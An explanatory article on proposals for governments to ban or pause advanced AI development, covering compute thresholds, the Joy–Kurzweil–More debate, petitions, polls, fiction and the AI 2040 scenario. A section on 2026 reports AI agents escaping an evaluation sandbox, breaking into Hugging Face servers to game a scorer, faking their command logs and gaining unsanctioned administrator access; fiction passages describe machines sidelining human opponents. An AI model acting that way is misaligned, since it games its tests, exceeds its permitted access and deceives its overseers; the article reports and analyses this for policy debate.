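# National Bans on AI Development: The Case for Giving Up Advanced AI and What It Would Cost

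## What does it mean for a government to give up AI development?

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, each of which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some writers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop these companies. They mainly fear that people could lose control of future systems, and many of them think this could lead to human extinction. The bans they propose range from outlawing one kind of system that nobody has built yet to having governments switch off the chips that run today's chatbots.

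The general name for such a step is relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology because of its dangers, even though one could. The computer scientist Bill Joy used the word this way in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), with the US abandonment of biological weapons as his example.

Ordinary regulation allows a technology to exist and sets terms for it. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large AI companies report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, according to the legal scholar Kate Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). A company that complied could still train whatever it liked. A month earlier, the US government had used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public. That was harsher, but it only restricted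 access to finished models, whereas relinquishment means not making them at all.

### Training, inference and compute

Most proposals target general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines this as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming or operating a computer. Developers train it in two stages instead of programming its behaviour line by line. In the first stage, they feed billions or trillions of examples to a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A cheaper second stage refines the result, often through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high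 score. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier AI.

Inference means running a finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, and it needs far less hardware than training. Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Californian organisation that favours a halt.) The finished model is a file, which for the leading open models is about a terabyte and fits on a disk from any electronics shop. When a company publishes that file, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download, alter and run it, and the company cannot withdraw the copies.

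Compute is the usual word for the calculation all this takes. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, so 1,000 of them working at half that speed need about 23 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of operations that may go into training one model.

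### Four widths of ban

The narrowest ban covers only superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public firmly backs it. Under this kind of law, people could keep using every AI product now on sale and expect better ones, and firms could keep training large models that fall short of superintelligence. The limit is hard to set because nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, as Aaron Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A law that applies only once a superintelligence exists would come too late to prevent one. The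 bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would ban superintelligence and also systems with certain precursor traits.

A threshold ban avoids the hard question by setting a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, drafted an agreement that forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone, so it combines a ban with ordinary regulation. Existing models stay legal to run. People would keep today's chatbots and firms their coding assistants, but neither would get successors trained at a larger scale. A hospital could adapt an existing model to its X-ray images, within a limit on that kind of retraining, or train a small model of its own. It could not keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a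 monitored facility. (Sixteen such chips at half speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.) The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given ability with less computation and would otherwise weaken any fixed limit.

Proposals differ widely on where to set the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that name a figure set ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The lowest ceiling is a quarter of that, so it would forbid repeating the training of models already in use, while the highest would allow models trained with 250 times as much compute as R1.

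Under a ban on all development of general-purpose AI, nobody may train a new model of any size to do many tasks. People keep the existing models, which slowly go out of date, and firms can still build narrow software such as a fraud filter or a program that reads one type of scan. But the boundary between general-purpose and narrow AI is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of problems. A legislature that used this definition would stop work on such tools for biologists as well as on chatbots.

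The widest ban forbids use as well as development. It shuts down chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, leaving people with ordinary software and whatever narrow AI the law allows. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI at the beginning of 2026. A firm that has rebuilt its customer service around a model has to hire people or do without the service. Barnett treats shutting down chips as a last resort for states that cannot trust each other's monitoring. These states would turn the chips off and let rival inspectors check. But a government that acts late could also be pushed to control use, because once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, containing it means monitoring even the small clusters that could run it.

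### How long, and in how many countries

A ban has no end date, a moratorium lasts until a stated condition holds, and a pause runs for a set or short time. People use these terms more loosely in public. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition but names the conditions for lifting it, which makes it a call for a moratorium. The Scher draft is also a moratorium, and it could last decades. Length matters partly because of overhang, the chips and ideas that build up during a stop and could make progress jump when it ends.

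A ban's reach may be a single country acting unilaterally or many countries that bind themselves together. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition, and argue that a halt must cover every country to be effective. If a country acts alone, the banned activity may move, along with its firms and staff, to countries that still allow it, a problem known as leakage. Any width can be combined with any duration and any reach, so two people who both favour "a ban on AI" may agree on very little. One may mean a six-month American pause on the largest training runs, and the other a permanent worldwide end to general-purpose AI.

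### Loss of control, and why it points at development

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system that acts against their interests. Official definitions differ on how hard the loss must be to reverse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. The 2026 safety report's definition, as given in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A policy practitioner says in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", which technically includes a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails.

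Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose dividing this into three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt.

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The damage stays below the level at which US security agencies speak of a national event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containment is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
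- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The paper derives the degrees from 12 scenarios in the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both scales, and does not estimate how likely any scenario is. The case for relinquishment rests mostly on strict loss of control, but the incidents so far have been of a much lower degree.

Governments allow most dangerous products and punish their misuse, but a law against misuse has no user to deter if an AI system acts against its own makers' wishes. The harm may also begin in training or in-house testing, before any customer has used the product. The makers cannot simply repair the system either. Scher and colleagues stress that a model's behaviour comes out of hundreds of billions of weights or more, which no one can adjust by hand to give it a particular goal. The *International AI Safety Report*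 notes that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes testing before release less useful.

A government that orders a dangerous model deleted may be unable to prove to a rival that no copy survives. Barnett concludes that never training such a model is far easier than containing it afterwards. He applies the same reasoning to models that could do little direct harm but could automate AI research, because a handful of chips running such a model might help produce a more dangerous one.

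The case for giving up AI development assumes that somebody would otherwise train a model too dangerous to contain. If developers can keep their models contained, a government could get much of the same protection from rules on testing and security while giving up less, and the argument for stopping development is much weaker. Much of the disagreement over relinquishment is about whether developers will be able to do this.

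### What made the fear concrete in 2026

The 2026 safety report, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. That judgment began to look out of date in July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running AI agents (models equipped with tools to act on their own) through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each requires the agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have no solution.

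OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and separately. Agents that got stuck discovered they could use a shared store of software packages to leave each other notes and reach the internet. They then used login credentials they found exposed online and several previously unknown security flaws to run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they expected an automated scorer to reject any string obtained in the wrong way, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about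 how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test ran no such check. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. METR also found that agents had faked the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts, in small trials as far as it could tell. Its team of three had six days on site, left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

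OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". On Stix and colleagues' scale it looks like a deviation, because Hugging Face cut off the intruders and OpenAI later halted the runs and quarantined the model chiefly responsible. But OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, more than two months after the first unsanctioned note on 12 May. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters that same day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) records that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes in internal testing. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

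Sceptics such as Klonick and the computer scientist Cal Newport, both writing before METR published its report, blamed the episode on a badly run laboratory. Klonick argued that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment, and that the remedy is to regulate the companies. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, blamed OpenAI's sloppiness and saw nothing rogue in the episode, since people build systems for ExploitGym precisely to get past restrictions and break into servers. OpenAI later found some support for their view. The news site CyberScoop reported its finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring about the product but less so about training, where the models began sending unsanctioned messages.

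In November, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. The article relies on testimony and doesn't measure how many employees hold either view. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

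## How has relinquishment been argued for and against since 2000?

Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when he published his essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, but two conversations had alarmed him. In 1998 he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would become robots or fuse with them. The next summer a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for human-level AI.

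### Joy's argument

Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included AI. His first premise was that the products of all three can copy themselves, so that "one bot can become many", whereas a bomb explodes only once. His second was that making them requires no rare materials or large plants. Building a nuclear weapon took uranium or plutonium and closely guarded information, but knowledge alone would soon let a small group, or one person, cause a catastrophe on purpose or by accident. He added that companies were developing these technologies for profit, so no government could keep them inside a national laboratory.

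Joy then ruled out defence. He argued that a nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet, which the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, might itself attack living things. He expected shields against dangerous robots or engineered germs to come too late and to have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative".

Joy also took seriously a slower way of losing control, described in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Even if nobody built a hostile robot, people might hand over one decision after another because machines' decisions gave better results, until society became so complex that switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

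Bill Joy's proposal was much vaguer than his reasons for it. He called for "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he named no experiment or machine to forbid, and he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. He thought humanity would have to agree on where it was heading before it could work out what to relinquish. He was more definite about enforcement. Inspectors would have to check companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

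His main precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. As he told it, the United States realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them is arming its own enemies. He also described a failed plan, presented to the United Nations in 1946, to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

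### Kurzweil's and More's replies

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the danger and said he often defended him against people who thought such machines impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that this would mean telling millions of people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatments, and that it would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that did it while others competed. He also doubted that anyone could separate the bad parts of technology from the good. Nanotechnology, for instance, was where the general trend towards smaller parts was leading, and countless projects with different goals were contributing to it. If governments banned it, the work would go underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that only a worldwide totalitarian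 system could stop progress on all these fronts.

Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything able to replicate itself in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which each machine would have to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. He thought regulators, police surveillance and technical defences could deal with the remaining risks, and he offered computer viruses as a test case. Viruses also copy themselves, and people had feared that they would destroy computer networks. He estimated, without giving a source, that the damage came to less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and the links between them.

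The philosopher Max More had attacked Joy's essay more harshly in May, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted using technology to overcome human limits, including death. More thought worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance of success, because six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical and military advantages, and that forcing them would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He argued that a partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible countries and leave the technology to everyone else, and that open societies should therefore speed up and work on defences.

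More also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and unbelief might mean losing everything. He agreed that relinquishment would be right if it drastically cut the risk of extinction and required giving up little, but denied that it would do either. He pointed out that illness and ageing already kill everyone, one person at a time, and that the technologies Joy feared might prevent this. Finally, he said that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it might still be the wrong choice for people who value knowledge and progress above safety, which is a disagreement that evidence could not settle.

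### How the premises have held up

Joy's concern about copying applies to AI only after a model has been trained. Anyone who holds the finished model can duplicate it at almost no cost, but knowledge alone isn't enough to produce a frontier model, because training one takes so many chips. Until training ends, frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons than the self-copying machines in his essay. A ban on training is therefore more practical than he had reason to expect, since inspectors can find a building full of chips more easily than they can track the spread of knowledge. This advantage will shrink if algorithmic progress greatly reduces the number of chips needed.

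For the same reason, Kurzweil's warning about underground work is weaker for frontier AI than it was for nanotechnology. It would be hard to hide 100,000 chips from a determined government. His objection would still apply to a ban that covered small models. Developers in a country without a ban would have no need to hide. This is More's point about disarmament, and it is still the most common objection to a country banning AI alone.

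The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy's essay suggests. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but the 1972 treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Biological weapons also had no customers outside the military, while general-purpose AI is a mass-market product. Joy partly acknowledged this difference when he wrote that his three technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses".

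Kurzweil's comparison with viruses assumes that defenders can learn from each attack. He argued that deadlier threats would provoke a much more intense response, which seems likely, but that response would still come after the first harm. Hugging Face survived the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and could strengthen its security afterwards. If people permanently lost control of a more capable system, they would not get that chance. The dispute over defence therefore depends on whether people can recover from the first serious failure, and past recoveries cannot settle that question.

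Kurzweil's objection about lost cures is strongest against a ban on all general-purpose AI and weakest against one that covers only superintelligence, though even that ban would give up any medicine a controllable superintelligence might have found. Kurzweil thought he and Joy disagreed only about how narrowly to define what should be given up, and much of the present debate is still about that.

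In 2015 the researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of existing proposals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person.) They sorted the proposals into actions by society, outside constraints on an AI system, and constraints built into its design. The first group included two forms of relinquishment. "Outlaw AGI" would ban the research. "Restrict hardware" came from the programmer Anthony Berglas, who wanted to stop the production of more powerful processors and destroy some existing ones. The survey also cited the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had pointed out that progress in chips depends on a few very expensive factories, which governments could easily find and regulate.

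Sotala and Yampolskiy judged that neither form was viable. In their view, relinquishment had the same problems as regulation, only worse, and no society had ever permanently given up such a general and widely useful technology. This lack of precedent counts heavily against a permanent ban but less against a moratorium. Branwen's remark about the concentration of hardware still applies, since the compute thresholds in today's proposals rely on it.

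### From essays to petitions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 33,700 people signed it, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

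The request avoided most of what Kurzweil and More had objected to in 2000, since it closed no field of research and could have ended within a year. But no leading developer paused, and no government required a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. One likely reason the request failed is that any company that stopped alone would have lost ground to those that kept training.

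The institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which addressed no particular company and set no date. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was "not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023". The signatories had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

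The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reproduces the full statement, a single sentence calling for a prohibition that would be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Because both conditions must hold, superintelligence would stay illegal even if researchers agreed that they knew how to control it, as long as most people did not want it. This goes further than Joy, whose case rested on danger alone. The statement does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough. A short petition can leave that open, but a law would have to specify who decides, or the prohibition could become permanent by default.

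### The companies ask for a slowdown

CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* describes a July 2026 letter from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. They asked the government to build the means to slow development, which is a much weaker request than asking it to stop development.

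Amodei went further on 11 September and said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*. He promised to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal work and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, so that competitors could coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this, and Musk agreed. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

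President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He said "we can put guardrails", but he wanted to keep the American lead over China, and he said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He thus denied both that loss of control is a real prospect and that a country could safely slow down if it were. He gave no argument for the first denial in these remarks. The second is the old objection that rivals will continue.

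David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree between themselves not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that they needed neither an antitrust waiver, which would let them "form a cartel", nor a government approval process, because market pressure and product liability (a maker's duty to pay for the harm its products do) already keep them in check.

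Sacks has a point about motives, since an approval process could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors. But his advice doesn't solve the companies' problem. Each is free to slow down alone, but fears doing so while the others do not. An agreement among them would remove that fear, but antitrust law exists to police agreements between competitors to hold back. Liability works through compensation after the fact, so it does little about an accident during in-house testing that leaves nobody able to sue or pay. It may work well for lesser harms, and it doesn't require officials to predict which model will be dangerous.

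### What Americans tell pollsters

Most polls are about the speed of AI development, and the answers have been fairly steady. The table below covers three polls with published dates, samples and answer options: Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute commissioned; the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026); and an AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

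| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% said never, or only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable (30% said never); 16% favoured normal business or full speed; 16% were in between |
| Bryson Gillette | Same survey | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in support |
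| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026, 5,119 US adults | The pace at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 24 to 28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | The pace at which AI is developing | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Despite their nearly identical results, the last two polls cannot show whether the July break-in changed anyone's mind, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose a speed. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is nearly the reverse of the president's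 ranking.

Public support for slowing AI depends a good deal on how pollsters word the question. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, while YouGov found 58% to 61% in support with other phrasings. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the gap. Asked to choose in an Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time "even if that delays breakthroughs", and 23% wanted speed even if that meant mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). That question at least mentions a drawback, but not one that respondents would notice in their own lives, such as losing a chatbot or a job.

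The Bryson Gillette survey comes closest to testing support for a ban. Respondents first saw a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The survey's 64% combines the 30% who answered "never", and so want something like a permanent ban, with the 34% who would accept development after proof of safety, which is a moratorium. Nearly three-quarters of the same sample also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have backed both that and an immediate pause. People who support a pause in a poll may want caution in general. That would fit CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll whose headline finding was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

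### Who holds which position now

The main camps in late 2026 divide on different premises, so evidence that would move one may leave another where it was.

- **Prohibition or a slowdown.** The campaigner Andrea Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Amodei and Altman want to keep building more slowly, under outside scrutiny. They divide on whether developers would recognise a model too dangerous to contain before they had trained it.
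- **A ban on superintelligence or a compute threshold.** Signatories of the 2025 Statement want to prohibit a kind of system, while Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop large training runs well before that point. The premise in dispute is whether a law can identify superintelligence early enough to prevent it.
- **A slowdown with or without the state.** Amodei and Sacks both accept that companies may slow down. Amodei thinks that competitors need legal room to do it together, and Sacks thinks they can simply choose to.
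- **A voluntary slowdown or none.** Sacks would leave the choice to the companies. Trump regards the American lead as too valuable to risk, and the dangers as things that won't happen.
- **Prohibition or the race.** Miotti and Trump disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all. Even if they agreed on that, they could still divide on whether an American halt would prevent it or only change the country where it happens.

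## What do imagined bans show, in fiction and in policy scenarios?

No country has banned frontier AI, so anyone studying how a ban might unfold has to imagine one. Novelists have done this since 1872. More recently, policy researchers have written year-by-year stories about slowing or stopping AI, partly to test whether their own plans are coherent.

### Bans in fiction

The narrator of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) reaches a hidden country where his watch alarms the magistrate. Centuries earlier, its inhabitants had been better engineers than the Victorians. Then a professor argued in "The Book of the Machines" that machines would eventually supplant people. He admitted that no existing machine was a threat, but noted that conscious animals had evolved on a once lifeless planet and that machines were changing far faster than animals. He feared "the extraordinary rapidity with which they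 are becoming something very different". He answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce by noting that they already make other machines, and that red clover cannot reproduce without bees either. He also thought that people already spent much of their lives tending machines, and that waiting would only deepen their dependence.

The professor wanted to destroy everything invented in the previous 300 years. His compatriots argued for several years over whether washerwomen could keep a certain kind of mangle. They settled on 271 years, which was just long enough to include the mangle, and outlawed all new inventions. The opponents of machinery won the civil war that followed, which is said to have killed half the population.

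Butler was writing satire, so his casualty figure is not a real estimate, but the cut-off date is a clever legal device. Nobody in Erewhon could agree on which machines were dangerous, so they chose a limit that anyone could check. Today's compute thresholds serve the same purpose and have the same drawback, which is that they also restrict some harmless things.

In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), unions fear for jobs and religious groups object to robots on principle. Between 2003 and 2007, most governments ban robots on Earth except for research, and the manufacturer turns to customers in space. The ban does not cover stationary computers, and people eventually lose control to a few of these, known as the Machines. By the last story, the Machines plan the world's economy, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they are quietly moving their opponents out of positions of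 influence. She approves, because she thinks the Machines know best what is good for humanity.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than 10,000 years after the Butlerian Jihad, a 93-year crusade against computers and conscious robots. Its commandment, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind", survives in scripture, so religion is the main means of enforcing the ban. A character gives a reason for the crusade that differs from the usual one today. She explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines, which let other people with machines enslave them. The ban did not end this concentration of human power, since an emperor and a few noble houses rule the galaxy. People trained as human computers do the calculations, and starship navigators need a drug found on only one planet, which rival factions fight to control. Two worlds known for their machines,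 Ix and Richese, escaped the worst of the crusade.

In the first season of the series *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), android workers destroy the shipyards on Mars and kill more than 92,000 people. The Federation, a union of planets that includes Earth, bans synthetic beings. It also abandons the rescue of a neighbouring people, the Romulans, whose sun is about to explode, because the attack destroyed the rescue fleet. A leading researcher goes into hiding and keeps building androids. It later turns out that a secret Romulan society staged the attack to provoke the ban, because it believed synthetic life would lead to the end of all other life. The Federation lifts the ban after 14 years. During the ban, starships carry talking holograms that seem about as intelligent as the androids, and nobody proposes banning them.

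The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described 12 possible long-term futures in his non-fiction book *Life 3.0* (2017), and in two of them people prevent superintelligence themselves. In the first, named after Orwell's *1984*, a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research, and people lose a great deal of freedom. In the second, "reversion", society gives up most modern technology, including medicine, and returns to older technology in the style of the Amish. The *1984* scenario fits Kurzweil's and More's warnings about tyranny, but Tegmark was describing permanent bans, not a moratorium on large training runs.

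Someone drafting a real ban could use these stories as a list of things to check, such as whether the definition misses an equally dangerous system, as in Asimov and *Picard*, or who gains power once the machines are gone, as in *Dune*. Because a ban that worked quietly would make a dull plot, the stories don't show how often bans fail.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed policy scenario about slowing AI is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the project. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast and ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains its ground rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves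 as they would in real life, including trying to thwart America when it suits them.

**The trigger.** Kokotajlo went through the opening years in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, which changes little. By 2028 AI companies may be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its military, and AI dominates the presidential election. The candidates debate five plans:

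- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.
- Plan C gives up a few months of the American lead over China, which is about six months, to work on safety.
- Plan B also slows down a little, and holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- Plan A is a deal with China to slow down.
- Plan S is a deal with China to shut AI development down.

The new president chooses Plan A in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

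China agrees to the deal because it is losing, and an enforced tie is better than defeat. Neither government trusts the other, so both declare their chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing. New chips are easy to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres, and by the scenario's estimate could find 98.5% of them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the initial monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the hardware would take one or two years to develop.

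All new training stops at first, according to *Executive summary* by the blogger hardlyworking1. Inspectors can restrict a data centre to inference by limiting the bandwidth between its chips, which makes training very inefficient. After long negotiations, training resumes under a policy called total research transparency. Companies must publish their algorithms and open their research to outsiders, but they keep the weights of their best models secret so that nobody can run them covertly. The two governments ban research they consider too dangerous and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They stop raising it around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost everything. Millions or billions of AI workers then spend about five years on alignment. In 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the most dangerous government powers, such as control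 of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

Plan A is a short moratorium, followed by several years of strict regulation and a second moratorium. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Under the deal in this scenario, people keep their chatbots, and their conversations stay as private as they are now. The existing companies still train and sell models. Firms build data centres faster than ever, which is dangerous because any later race would start with far more chips. The proposed remedy is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". America puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, so that each country's chips are within easy reach of its rival. If the deal collapses, the owners are supposed to destroy their chips rather than let the rival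 seize them.

**Growth and work.** American output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. They also limit the number of robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, quotes a US cap of 80 million robots in 2032, with permits at around 200,000 dollars each, and puts growth at roughly 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Seven years of that would make the economy about 60 times as large. At 3% a year, it would grow by less than a quarter over the same period. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizen's dividend replaces wages. Alexander puts the dividend at 25,000 dollars per person in 2033 and 1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices, while the review gives 45,000 dollars for 2032.

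The growth in these figures comes from AI that can do nearly every job, which the plan allows companies to build and sell. A government that banned training at 2026 levels would get none of that growth, so the figures don't show that slowing AI would cost little. The reviewer thinks 30% to 60% growth is more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also considers the economic forecasts too optimistic, although he thinks the plan would survive much slower growth.

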